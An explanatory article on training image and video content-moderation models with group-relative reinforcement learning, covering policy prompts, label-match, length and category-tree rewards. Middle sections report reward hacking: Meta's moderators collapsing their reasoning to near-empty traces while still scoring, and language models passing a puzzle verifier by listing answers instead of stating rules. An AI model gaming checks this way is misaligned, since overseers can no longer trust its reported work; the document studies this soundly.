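# Turning written content policies into rewards for training image and video moderation models

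## Content policies, moderation models and group-relative training

Content moderation means checking what people post or advertise on an online platform against the platform's written rules, its content policy. Large platforms receive far more material than their staff could look at, so for years they have trained software to imitate the decisions of human moderators. Since 2025 several groups, most of them at platform companies, have instead used reinforcement learning to train vision-language models to apply the policy. These are language models that accept images or video frames as well as text. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

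A content policy is prose, often many pages long, and developers can turn it into a numeric reward in more than one way. The choice of method matters most for borderline posts, where a model that copies past decisions and one that applies the policy text can give different answers.

### What a policy contains

YouTube's *Illegal or regulated goods or services policies* is a fairly typical content policy. YouTube bans using the site to sell any of a list of things, from alcohol and nicotine to firearms and organs, and also bans some depictions, such as "showing minors drinking alcohol". It allows some other content but restricts it to adult viewers, such as a video that promotes a cannabis dispensary. It makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context and for material in the public interest, such as parliamentary proceedings, but not for content intended to sell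 the listed goods. A first offence usually brings a warning, and three strikes within 90 days can end a channel.

The layout of such a document can itself cause moderation errors. YouTube's exception for educational material has its own section near the bottom of the page. Some of the bans repeat it (the one on steroids covers only "non-educational content"), but the ban on showing minors drinking does not. A human or automated moderator that read only that ban could wrongly remove a documentary about teenage alcoholism.

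Definitions differ between platforms too. TikTok bans advertisements that show underage drinking, and its advertising policy defines "youth" as users aged 13 to 17. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, defines a minor as anyone aged between 3 and 18. Taken literally, these definitions make a ten-year-old holding a beer in an advertisement a minor on Xiaohongshu but not a "youth" on TikTok. A human moderator would be very unlikely to approve the advertisement for that reason, but a model that applied TikTok's definition word for word might.

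Xiaohongshu's definition comes from Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal Moderation via Policy-Aligned Reasoning and Hierarchical Labeling*, who quote several of the platform's clauses while presenting Hi-Guard, a moderation system whose reward follows the policy's category tree. One of those clauses makes a good running example. It covers "explicit or implicit depictions of minors consuming alcohol", and its examples include holding a beer bottle and merely being in an alcohol-related setting. The clause sits at the end of a four-level path:

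Minor → Inappropriate Behavior Involving Minors → Delinquent Social Atmosphere → Underage Drinking

Each level has its own definition. The third, for example, covers minors who imitate bad adult habits such as smoking, fighting or going to nightclubs. Li and colleagues illustrate this clause with a post titled "Let's Go! Bar Party", for which the correct answer is the full path. The post's author describes sneaking into a bar, telling the staff she and her friends were 20, and trying vodka. The picture shows two girls in a bar, one with a beer.

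That post is easy to judge. Some posts would be harder if the clause had an exception. This one is invented for illustration and is not in Xiaohongshu's rules: *a depiction does not break the clause if it belongs to a public-health campaign against underage drinking.* A health ministry's poster might show a fifteen-year-old with a beer bottle, next to a line about liver damage. Everything visible in the photograph would match the clause, and only the poster's purpose would exempt it.

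### From guidelines to a classifier

Platforms usually rely on human annotators to turn such rules into a model. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes this process based on experience at Spotify, the music platform. Policy staff turn the rules into guidelines, annotators label posts by the guidelines, and engineers train a classifier (a model that outputs a category) on the labelled posts. The classifier never receives the rules, so it can learn about the public-health exception only from posters that annotators marked as allowed, if the training set contains any. Annotators also disagree. And when a platform revises a guideline, relabelling the old data is often impractical, as Palla and colleagues point out, so much of the training set may reflect a rule that no longer exists.

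Good labels are slow to make. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Meta. Policy makers first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Many of these labels need further rounds of correction. Getting from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones raises the labelling cost at least tenfold and usually takes several months, during which the policy can easily change.

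Once trained, moderation models work alongside human moderators. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general and covering the second half of 2025, describes one such arrangement. Automated systems check each post before publication. If they find a possible violation, they either send the post to a human moderator or, when confidence is high, remove it outright, which TikTok reserves for clear-cut matters such as nudity and youth safety. The moderators' decisions then serve as feedback for the models. Besides keeping or deleting a post, TikTok can leave it up but withhold it from the recommendation feed, issue a warning, or suspend some of an account's features. TikTok said it was "starting to use" language models, and its example of a multimodal one was a tool that extracts factual claims from videos for people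 to check.

### Putting the policy in the prompt

A language model can take instructions in ordinary prose, so a platform can paste its policy into the prompt (the model's input) together with the post and ask for a decision. Palla and colleagues call this policy-as-prompt. It is attractive because an edit to the policy can change enforcement the same day, without new labels or retraining.

Their own test showed that rewording a policy can change a model's decisions. With moderators from a music platform, they collected 2,115 user requests for playlists, labelled by category of violation, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classify them from written category descriptions. They then rewrote the descriptions in several ways, trying to keep the meaning constant. A version with headings and bullet points gave the highest accuracy and a wordy version the lowest. Two other versions, one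 with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, had nearly equal accuracy, at 78.90 and 78.97 per cent, but the model classified some of the same requests differently under the two. Adding facts and examples to the descriptions raised average accuracy, though unevenly across categories. The test covered only short texts and one model that had not been trained for the task, so it does not show how much training could reduce this sensitivity to wording.

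Vision-language moderators combine this kind of prompt with training. Liu and colleagues give their model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B in many of the experiments, a task instruction, the policy and the content. The model writes out its reasoning, called the reasoning trace, and then gives its decision as a short structured record with one entry for each step of the policy and one for the conclusion. Li and colleagues ask for at least twenty words of reasoning inside one pair of tags, followed by either the full category path or the words "No Risk" inside another pair. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), a safety filter for text, images, video and audio, has the same layout.

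When the trace comes first, it often contains the conclusion before the model reaches the decision, and Liu and colleagues found that the probabilities the model gave to "violation" bunched near 0 and 1. This makes them less useful to a platform that wants to adjust its cut-off, for example by raising it when wrongful removals are a greater concern than missed violations. Liu and colleagues got a more graduated score by sampling several traces for each post and averaging the results, with little further benefit beyond about four.

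### Labels, prompt and reward

The policy can enter training through the labels, the prompt or the reward, and the health poster example shows why it helps to distinguish them.

An annotator who knows the policy's exception will label the poster as allowed. But the model receives only the label, which is also consistent with many wrong rules, such as that posters are always allowed or that a ministry's logo makes anything acceptable.

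Including the policy in the prompt gives the model the wording of the exception along with the poster, but does not guarantee that the model uses it. If the policy text never varies during training and the pictures alone are enough to predict the labels, a model can get full reward without using the policy.

The simplest reward is 1 when the model's decision matches the recorded label and 0 otherwise, so it adds no information about the policy beyond the label itself. Other rewards add knowledge of the policy that no single label contains. For example, a scorer might check whether the reasoning trace considers the poster's purpose, or penalize confusing two neighbouring categories more heavily than confusing two distant ones.

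Most systems called "policy-aligned" combine all of these. Liu and colleagues use expert labels, put the policy in the prompt, and base part of the reward on checking the trace against policy-based criteria. Li and colleagues put category definitions in the prompt and use the category tree for both the labels and the reward. *BLM-Guard* (2026), a moderator for video advertisements, trains first on supervised examples with written reasoning, then with a reward that combines a correctness rule, a critique guided by principles, and a format check. If such a system outperforms an older one, readers cannot tell from the headline figure which ingredient caused the improvement.

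Li and colleagues tested the effect of written policy definitions with an ablation, in which researchers add or remove one ingredient at a time. They began with a model trained by reinforcement learning on label agreement and correct format, with only the category names in its prompt. Adding the definitions to the prompt, with the same kind of reward, raised accuracy from 72.82 to 75.84 per cent on categories covered by the training data and from 62.68 to 73.81 per cent on categories absent from it. The definitions therefore helped most where the model had no past labels to learn from, and a better reward does not explain the gain. Reward design has received less attention. *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* (2026), on fraudulent inducements in short videos, still describes it as underexplored, although the training method itself is widely used.

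### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is simpler than reinforcement learning as a way to train a moderator, and reinforcement learning often starts from a model trained this way. SFT adjusts the model's weights to make the approved answer to a post more probable, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training minimises −log P(answer | post), averaged over the examples. The approved answer may be just a label or may include a reasoning trace. If it includes a trace, the model learns to reproduce that particular trace, and SFT doesn't reward different reasoning that reaches the right decision equally well.

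Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, works from the model's own answers instead. ("Policy" in the name is reinforcement learning's word for the model under training and has no connection with content rules.) One round goes as follows:

1. The current model writes several answers to the same post, each with its own trace and decision.
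2. The reward function scores every answer.
3. Each score becomes an advantage, which measures how far the answer lies above or below its group.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in above-average answers and lowers it for the tokens in below-average ones.

The updated model then writes fresh answers to the next batch of posts. For answer i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

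In the bar post example, the model gives four answers, and each earns a reward of 1 if its decision matches the label. Two answers might find the violation and two miss it, only one might find it, or all four might agree.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

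These figures use the population standard deviation. An implementation that divides by n − 1 gets ±0.87 in the first row and +1.5 and −0.5 in the second, which changes only the size of the step. In the last row the formula would divide zero by zero, so Liu and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the result zero.

Four is a realistic group size, since Li and colleagues used it in training. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Larger groups give a steadier average to compare against. On one of Meta's tasks, Liu and colleagues found that the score rose from 0.17 with eight answers per post to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On a second task, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.64 over the same range.

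Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), GRPO's predecessor, trains a separate value model to predict how much reward to expect, and judges each answer against that prediction. GRPO compares each answer with the group average instead, so it does not need a value model. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this saves roughly half the memory and computation. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that people often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group.

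When the reward comes only at the end of an answer, every token in the answer receives the same advantage. Suppose one trace flags the bar post because the girls are visibly drinking and the caption reveals their age, and another flags it because the lighting looks seedy. Both reach the correct decision, so both earn +1 in the first row of the table. Training then reinforces the sentence about the lighting as much as the sentence about the caption.

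### Groups that teach nothing and groups that teach too much

Unanimous groups are a practical problem in training. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on failed training runs, calls this problem "advantage collapse" and lists the variance within groups among the first things to check when the reward is stuck at zero. *DAPO* (2025), which proposed several changes to GRPO, reports that the share of prompts the model always answers correctly keeps growing during training, so each batch contains fewer useful examples. Its remedy, dynamic sampling, draws extra prompts and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong until the batch is full. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that this requires the model to write more answers.

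Discarding posts that a model always gets right seems harmless, but discarding those it always gets wrong is more worrying in moderation because they may include rare exceptions. If a model wrongly flags the health poster in all four attempts, its rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and it learns nothing from the mistake, however often the poster comes up. *BLM-Guard* deliberately collects posts that the model got wrong in all four trial passes. Many of these would start out as dead groups if the reward only checked the label, but the method's extra reward components can still distinguish between wrong answers.

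Lopsided groups raise the opposite concern, that a rare answer can have too much influence on training. If a fraction p of the answers is correct and rewards are 0 or 1, each correct answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), so a single success among 64 attempts gets about +7.9. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation, which weights questions differently in training and creates what it calls a difficulty bias. A strong push towards a rare success may be tolerable for a mathematics problem with a reliable answer key, but moderation labels are less reliable. If an annotator forgot the exception and labelled the health poster a violation, three answers that correctly allow it would earn 0, while one that wrongly flags it would earn 1 and get an advantage of +1.73.

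### Limits on each update

GRPO inherits from PPO a brake on how far a batch of answers can move the model. Let ρ be the probability that the updated model gives a token, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the answer. Training maximises, for each token,

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε at 0.2, say, and an advantage of +1, the expression grows until the token has become 20 per cent more likely and then stays flat, so there is nothing to gain from pushing further. With an advantage of −1 the push stops once the token has become 20 per cent less likely. Taking the minimum keeps the brake off in the other direction: if a token from a bad answer has somehow become more likely, training can still pull it all the way back. The clip only comes into play when training makes several updates from the same answers. *DeepSeekMath*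 made a single update per batch, and on a first update ρ is exactly 1.

A second, optional restraint subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *DeepSeekMath* estimates for each token as x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.19 when the current model's is twice the reference model's. *DeepSeekMath* multiplies the estimate by 0.04, so doubling one token's probability adds less than 0.01 to the penalty, which becomes large only when the model drifts on a great many tokens.

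*Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty because without it a model might get better at the trained format while losing its ability to understand images or write coherently. Liu and colleagues set it to zero in all their moderation experiments and report consistently better results because the model explores more freely. The two positions are compatible because a moderation model can lose many abilities that a general assistant needs. Without the penalty, however, nothing in the objective protects abilities that the reward doesn't measure, and a label-match reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning trace. Li and colleagues' published objective for Hi-Guard has neither the clip nor the penalty, only the advantage multiplied by the log-probability of the predicted path. Two papers that both report using GRPO may therefore have constrained their models quite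 differently.

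## Rewarding agreement with the correct label

The bar post example uses a label-match reward, which is 1 if the decision matches the label on record and 0 otherwise. The rest of the answer doesn't affect the score. This reward is popular partly because a few lines of code can compute it, without a judge model or a person. It also extends easily to more than one decision. *GuardReasoner-Omni*, which checks both what a user asked an AI system and what the system replied, gives half a point for each correct decision.

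A format reward usually accompanies the accuracy reward, because the code has to find the model's decision before comparing it with the label. Li and colleagues give 1 if the reasoning and category path are inside the proper tags, and 0 otherwise. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), a paper on the mixed effects of reasoning in vision-language models, describes this pairing of accuracy and format rewards as widely adopted.

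Some developers add the format reward to the reward for a correct decision, and others multiply the two. Li and colleagues add them, so a wrong decision in the right format still gets the format point. *GuardReasoner-Omni* multiplies them, so an answer in the wrong format gets nothing even if its decision is correct. The difference matters mainly early in training. Once every answer in a group has the right format, an added format point raises each score and the group's mean by the same amount, so the advantages depend only on the decisions.

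This kind of format check covers only the tags. Li and colleagues' prompt asks for at least twenty words of reasoning between them, but a model could pass a tag-only check with one word or none.

### Why matching labels does not pin down the rule

A moderator can earn every available point under this reward without having learned the policy. The argument is short:

1. The reward depends only on the decision and the label. Two answers with the same decision earn the same amount, whatever reasoning led to them.
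2. Two different rules can give the same decision on every post in the training set.
3. A moderator that follows either rule therefore earns the same reward throughout training.
4. GRPO learns only from differences in reward, so the labels give it no way to prefer the rule in the policy.

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. In the underage-drinking example, with its invented exception for public-health campaigns, a moderator might learn to flag any picture that contains a beer and a young face. The table compares this shortcut with the clause on the bar post and some made-up posts.

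| Post | Clause | "Bottle plus young face" |
|---|---|---|
| Two girls in a bar, one with a beer | Violation | Violation |
| A teenager at a party with a beer bottle | Violation | Violation |
| A grandfather with a beer bottle | Allowed | Allowed |
| Children eating ice cream | Allowed | Allowed |
| A health ministry's poster of a fifteen-year-old with a beer bottle | Allowed | Violation |
| A fifteen-year-old at a nightclub's bar, with nothing in her hands | Violation | Allowed |
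| A woman of 25 who looks much younger, with a beer and a caption giving her age | Allowed | Violation |

If the training set contains only posts like the first four, the shortcut earns full marks.

Adding posts like the last three helps, since one correctly labelled poster is enough to make the two rules earn different totals. But such posts are rare. If one training post in a thousand separates the rules, the shortcut still earns 99.9 per cent of the reward. A moderator that always follows the shortcut also produces unanimous groups on those posts, so it learns nothing from them.

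This argument shows only that both rules earn the same reward, not that the moderator will learn the wrong one. A language model already understands ordinary prose well when training starts, so if the policy is in its prompt, it may apply the exception correctly from the start. If it doesn't, the label-match reward won't do much to correct it, and neither will supervised fine-tuning on bare labels.

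Experiments with logic puzzles provide evidence that training can push a model from the rule to a shortcut. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule that explained the direction, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The scoring program only checked whether the proposed rule gave the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so some models passed by listing the answer for each train, such as "train 0 is eastbound". To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and scored the same answer again, because a list of the old names would then fail while a real rule about red cars would still pass.

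GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models they tested, Helff and colleagues counted 40 in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, produced none. Those models differ from GPT-5 in many other ways, so a training experiment gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one base model, changing only the scoring program. The copy scored on the original puzzle increasingly passed that check while failing the renamed version, whereas the copy scored on the renamed puzzle showed almost no such gap.

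The puzzles are only loosely comparable to moderation. They contained the correct labels, so a model could copy them out, whereas a moderation model never sees the label and must find a cue in the post. Renaming is also a very clean test because everyone agrees that a train's name is irrelevant, and nobody can separate the relevant and irrelevant parts of a photograph as clearly. The experiment does support the general worry that when a check accepts both a rule and an easier shortcut, training can move a model towards the shortcut.

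### Meta's moderators stop explaining themselves

In a Meta study from December 2025, Liu and colleagues used GRPO with label-match rewards to train open Qwen models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-8B, on three classification tasks taken from Meta's products. In each task, the model decides whether some content violates a policy. The paper identifies the tasks only by number. The prompt contains the post, the policy, and the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts.

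With label matching as the reward, performance soon stopped improving. In a run that Liu and colleagues present as typical, the reasoning trace also shrank steadily, from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50. By the end, the model gave a very brief or empty explanation followed by "true" or "false".

Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. The name fits their aim, which was for the moderator to work through the policy step by step, because a label-match reward can keep rising after a moderator has stopped doing that in writing. If they had wanted only correct decisions, a moderator that reaches them in 40 words would be acceptable and would take less compute to run. The run doesn't show that the short traces caused the ceiling. Both might have occurred because the moderator had learned all it could from the labels.

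The shorter traces also distorted another measurement. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, along with a separate tool for detecting unsupported claims, to check whether the traces stuck to the facts in the policy. The measured error rate fell during training, but they found that the moderator's grounding in the policy had not improved. They attribute most of the fall to length, because a trace that makes fewer factual statements has fewer chances to get one wrong. An error rate for reasoning traces is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the traces are.

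### What could make a trace shrink

The label-match reward is the same for a long trace and a short one, so it allows traces to shrink. Something else must make them shrink rather than grow or stay the same length.

One possibility is that short answers are right slightly more often. In a long trace, the model has more chances to reverse a correct initial judgment or break the required format. Even a small difference would add up over many rounds of training.

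The way the update is calculated can also favour short answers. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* averages the update over the tokens in each answer, so each token in a correct 50-token answer gets five times the push of a token in an equally correct 250-token answer. Among wrong answers, this averaging favours length, because each token in a longer answer is pushed down less. The effect on correct answers comes to dominate as the moderator becomes more accurate. Liu and colleagues normalise over whole answers instead, to reduce this kind of bias.

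Traces also shrank in a study that kept the KL penalty, so the lack of one may not explain why they shrank in Meta's moderator, even though the penalty would have kept it closer to a model that writes long traces.

*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to classify memes, using two public research datasets rather than a platform's enforcement records. One has about 11,000 English memes labeled hateful or not hateful. The other, ArMeme, has 5,725 Arabic images in four categories: propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, and other. The model writes a private reasoning trace, then a label, then a short explanation for the reader. Training began with supervised examples, some with reasoning traces written by GPT-4.1. It continued with GRPO, using sixteen answers per meme and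 a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05.

Without a term in the reward to prevent it, the model shortened the trace or left it out and still received a high reward. The effect was strongest on ArMeme, where the average answer length fell quickly as the reward kept rising. Starting from a model already trained on GPT-4.1's traces slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

The reward in this study had separate terms for the explanation that follows the label. One favoured explanations of about 100 words, and another favoured wording close to a reference explanation. No such terms applied to the private trace. The model may have cut the trace in particular because it was the one long part of the answer that it could drop without directly losing reward.

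*GuardReasoner-Omni* also used GRPO with an accuracy reward and no term for length, but its answers barely changed in length. They went from 278 to 281 tokens in the 3-billion-parameter model and stayed at 280 in the 7-billion one. So a label-match reward can lead to shorter traces, but it doesn't always. The training set might account for some of the difference, because it included only items on which the model's sampled answers disagreed, and examining the evidence for longer may well help on those items. But the study differed from the other two in several ways, and no experiment has isolated the cause.

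### Rewarding length

The direct remedy is to reward the moderator for writing enough. Kmainasi and colleagues do this with a term for the length L of the reasoning trace, presumably counted in words:

- if L is 150 or more, the term equals 1;
- if L is below 150, the term equals exp(−(L − 150)² / (2 × 50²)).

The second line is one side of a bell curve, so the term falls slowly at first and then steeply. Its weight in the total reward is 0.10, compared with 0.35 each for the correct label and the correct format.

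| Length of trace | Value of the term | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 150 or more | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.061 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A trace of 400 earns no more than one of 150, so the term doesn't encourage padding beyond the threshold.

The length term adds at most a tenth of a point to the reward, but GRPO magnifies its effect. Suppose all sixteen answers to a meme have the right label and format, and their explanations score equally well. Eight have traces of length 150 and eight have traces of length 50, so their rewards differ by less than 0.09. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1, the same values the answers would get if eight were right and eight were wrong. The length term therefore has the most influence in unanimous groups, where the label reward is the same for every answer and provides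 no training signal. According to Kmainasi and colleagues, the term kept the length of the reasoning stable and prevented the collapse.

The length term had a much smaller effect on the decisions. Kmainasi and colleagues measured this effect with macro-F1. The F1 score combines recall, the share of real violations that a model finds, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Adding the length term raised macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.80 on the English memes and from 0.577 to 0.597 on the Arabic ones, where accuracy fell from 72.9 to 72.6 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run. Kmainasi and colleagues tested for statistical significance against each model's supervised starting point, but not against GRPO without the length term, so the gains from the term could be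 due to chance.

Meta's version rewards traces whose length falls within a target range. Liu and colleagues report its effect on their first task as F1 scores with intervals.

| Model | Rewards | Recall | Precision | F1 (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Label and format | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Label, format and length | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
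| Qwen3-8B | Label and format | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) |
| Qwen3-8B | Label, format and length | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) |

Liu and colleagues list the length reward among the changes that produced notable improvements, based on the seven-point gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This evidence is weak because the intervals overlap a good deal and Qwen3-8B didn't improve at all. The gain also came entirely from recall. The moderator caught more violations, but more than half of the posts it flagged still didn't violate the policy, just as before. A moderator that had learned to apply exceptions should wrongly flag fewer posts, and neither model did. Liu and colleagues got much larger gains when they added a judge model's score for the content of the trace.

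Some reasoning does seem to help with decisions. Kmainasi and colleagues tested nine models on classifying the memes, with and without step-by-step reasoning, before any training on the task. Reasoning raised average macro-F1 by 0.022 on the English memes and 0.079 on the Arabic ones. Part of the Arabic gain came from models that had hardly classified the memes at all when answering directly, such as a Llama model that labelled roughly 95 per cent of the images "not a meme". GPT-4.1 did slightly worse on the Arabic set when it reasoned first.

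After training, the advantage of a written trace is less clear. Kmainasi and colleagues also trained a related Qwen model as a plain classifier, which outputs only a category. On the Arabic memes, its macro-F1 was 0.594, compared with 0.597 for the reasoning model with the length term, and its accuracy was four points higher. On the English memes, the reasoning model was ahead, 0.80 to 0.77. If a model can match the labels this well without writing anything, it isn't surprising that a reward for matching labels fails to preserve the written trace.

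*GuardReasoner-Omni* even rewards brevity, by subtracting a penalty for length above a target. The penalty applies only to answers whose decisions are all correct, so that the model can still think at length about cases it gets wrong. This cut the average answer from about 280 tokens to 177. F1 on users' requests stayed level in the smaller model (86.19 to 86.20) and rose slightly in the larger one (86.05 to 86.39). On the AI system's replies, it rose from 71.43 to 72.77 in the smaller model and fell from 73.05 to 72.85 in the larger, so more than a third of the text was apparently unnecessary. But the shortened answers, at roughly 130 words, were still far longer than those left in Meta's collapsed run, so the result doesn't show that 40 words would be enough for a moderation model.

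A length reward favours longer answers whether or not the extra words are useful. A moderator shown the health ministry's poster could write 150 words describing the boy, the bottle and its label, then restate the definitions of all four levels of the category path, and conclude that the poster is a violation without considering its purpose. It could instead write: "This is a health ministry's campaign against underage drinking, so the exception applies. No Risk." If both answers appear in the same group, the reward for the correct label should outweigh the length term, and training will favour the short answer. But if the moderator flags the poster in every attempt, the answers' rewards differ only by length, and training reinforces the longest wrong ones.

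## Graded rewards from the policy's category tree

A label-match reward gives all wrong answers the same score. A moderator gets no reward for its decision whether it files the bar post under cruelty to animals or under underage smoking, although the second answer is nearly right. The policy's category tree contains the information needed to tell these mistakes apart, and looking up a position in the tree takes no more compute than comparing two labels.

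Hi-Guard, which Li and colleagues at Xiaohongshu and two Chinese universities first described in August 2025, uses the tree in this way. Its reward distinguishes between the two mistakes but, unexpectedly, penalizes the nearly right answer more.

### Two models in sequence

Xiaohongshu uses keyword matching and simple image recognition to settle the easy posts, and specialised models, one for each risk, to settle many of the rest. Hi-Guard handles the hard posts that remain, just before human moderators would see them. About one in five of these posts breaks a rule.

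Hi-Guard consists of two models. Li and colleagues trained the smaller one, Qwen2-VL-2B, by supervised fine-tuning to classify posts as safe or risky. Only the posts it labels risky go to the larger model, Qwen2-VL-7B, which outputs a full category path or "No Risk". They used GRPO only on the larger model. Running the larger model on fewer posts saves computation, but it can't catch violations that the smaller model labels safe.

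The larger model's prompt contains the definitions at all four levels of the tree, including those of each category's siblings (the other categories under the same parent). It also includes an instruction to explain the choice by comparing the selected category with its siblings.

### From a path to a number

The reward function goes through the predicted path one level at a time. At level l it gives:

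- 1 if the category is correct;
- −2^(l−1) if the category is a sibling of the correct one, which makes −1, −2, −4 and −8 at levels 1 to 4;
- 0 otherwise.

It averages the four numbers and adds 1 if the answer has the right format.

The "otherwise" case plays a smaller part than it seems to. In a tree, the first wrong category on a path is always a sibling of the correct one, and everything after it belongs to a different branch. So every well-formed wrong path contains a single penalty, followed by zeros. If the first mistake comes at level l, the average is

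((l − 1) − 2^(l−1)) / 4

which gives −0.25, −0.25, −0.50 and −1.25 for the four levels. "No Risk" has no place in the tree, so Li and colleagues set the value for confusing safe and risky content by hand, at −1.25, the same as the worst mistake inside the tree.

The table applies this to the bar post. "Underage Smoking" and the level 3 example are invented, and the other paths come from Li and colleagues.

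| Answer to the bar post | First mistake | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct path to Underage Drinking | None | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 + 1 | 2.00 |
| Violence and Abuse → Animal Harm → Abuse Acts → Cat Abuse | Level 1 | (−1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 + 1 | 0.75 |
| Minor → Vulgar Content Involving Minors → Minor in Inappropriate Attire → Underwear Exposure | Level 2 | (1 − 2 + 0 + 0)/4 + 1 | 0.75 |
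| Right first two levels, then "Dangerous Stunts" | Level 3 | (1 + 1 − 4 + 0)/4 + 1 | 0.50 |
| Right first three levels, then "Underage Smoking" | Level 4 | (1 + 1 + 1 − 8)/4 + 1 | −0.25 |
| No Risk | Safe/risky | −1.25 + 1 | −0.25 |
| Correct path, reasoning tags broken | None | 1 + 0 | 1.00 |
| Text that the program can't parse | – | 0 + 0 | 0.00 |

### Should a near miss score below a gross one?

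On this scale, labeling the bar post "cat abuse" earns a full point more than labeling it "underage smoking". An answer that the program can't parse earns a quarter of a point more than the "underage smoking" label.

Most work on category trees uses the opposite order. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) treats an image classifier's mistake as less severe the closer it lies to the truth in the tree. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives partial credit to answers in the correct subtree. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) includes a simple measure that takes the length of the longest path in the tree, subtracts the number of edges between the predicted and true categories, and divides the result by the length of the longest path. In a four-level tree the longest path has eight edges, four up and four down, so underage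 smoking would score (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75 and cat abuse (8 − 8)/8 = 0.

Li and colleagues reverse the order because models tend to confuse sibling categories. Their example is "excessive adultification of minors" and "inappropriate attire for minors", whose definitions overlap. They argue that such confusions lead to both over-flagging and under-enforcement, and that the finest distinctions are the most important and the most difficult. On this view, gross errors hardly need a deterrent, since the prompt guides the model down the tree and most of its mistakes are close to the right answer.

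Some older evidence gives reason to distrust partial credit. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) examined image classifiers that researchers had trained to make milder mistakes. Their mistakes became less severe on average, but largely because they made additional mild ones. Generous credit for near misses might likewise train a moderation model to choose categories close to the correct one instead of the correct one itself.

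Frequency is not a strong reason for a larger penalty, because a common mistake already appears in more groups and loses reward each time. The argument from importance depends on what the platform does with the category. If underage drinking and underage smoking both lead to removal, confusing them only gives the post's author a slightly wrong explanation. Predicting "No Risk" leaves the post online, yet earns the same −0.25.

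Which order is better also depends on what else is in the group, because GRPO never uses a reward on its own.

### What GRPO does to the penalties

Suppose a group contains only two different rewards, a higher one H and a lower one L, and a fraction p of the answers earns H. Then

mean = L + p(H − L)

standard deviation = (H − L)√(p(1 − p))

An answer that earned H lies (1 − p)(H − L) above the mean, and one that earned L lies p(H − L) below it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

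advantage of the higher answers = √((1 − p)/p)

advantage of the lower answers = −√(p/(1 − p))

The gap H − L cancels out. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the same two expressions for rewards of 0 and 1, and they hold for any other pair of values. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, gives an example with groups of two answers, where the reward pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce the same advantages.

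So if three of four answers to the bar post are correct and one is wrong, the wrong one gets −1.73 whether it named cat abuse or underage smoking. The penalties have an effect only when a group contains at least three different rewards, or different mistakes and no correct answer.

| Rewards in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 2.00, 2.00, 2.00, 0.75 (cat abuse) | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
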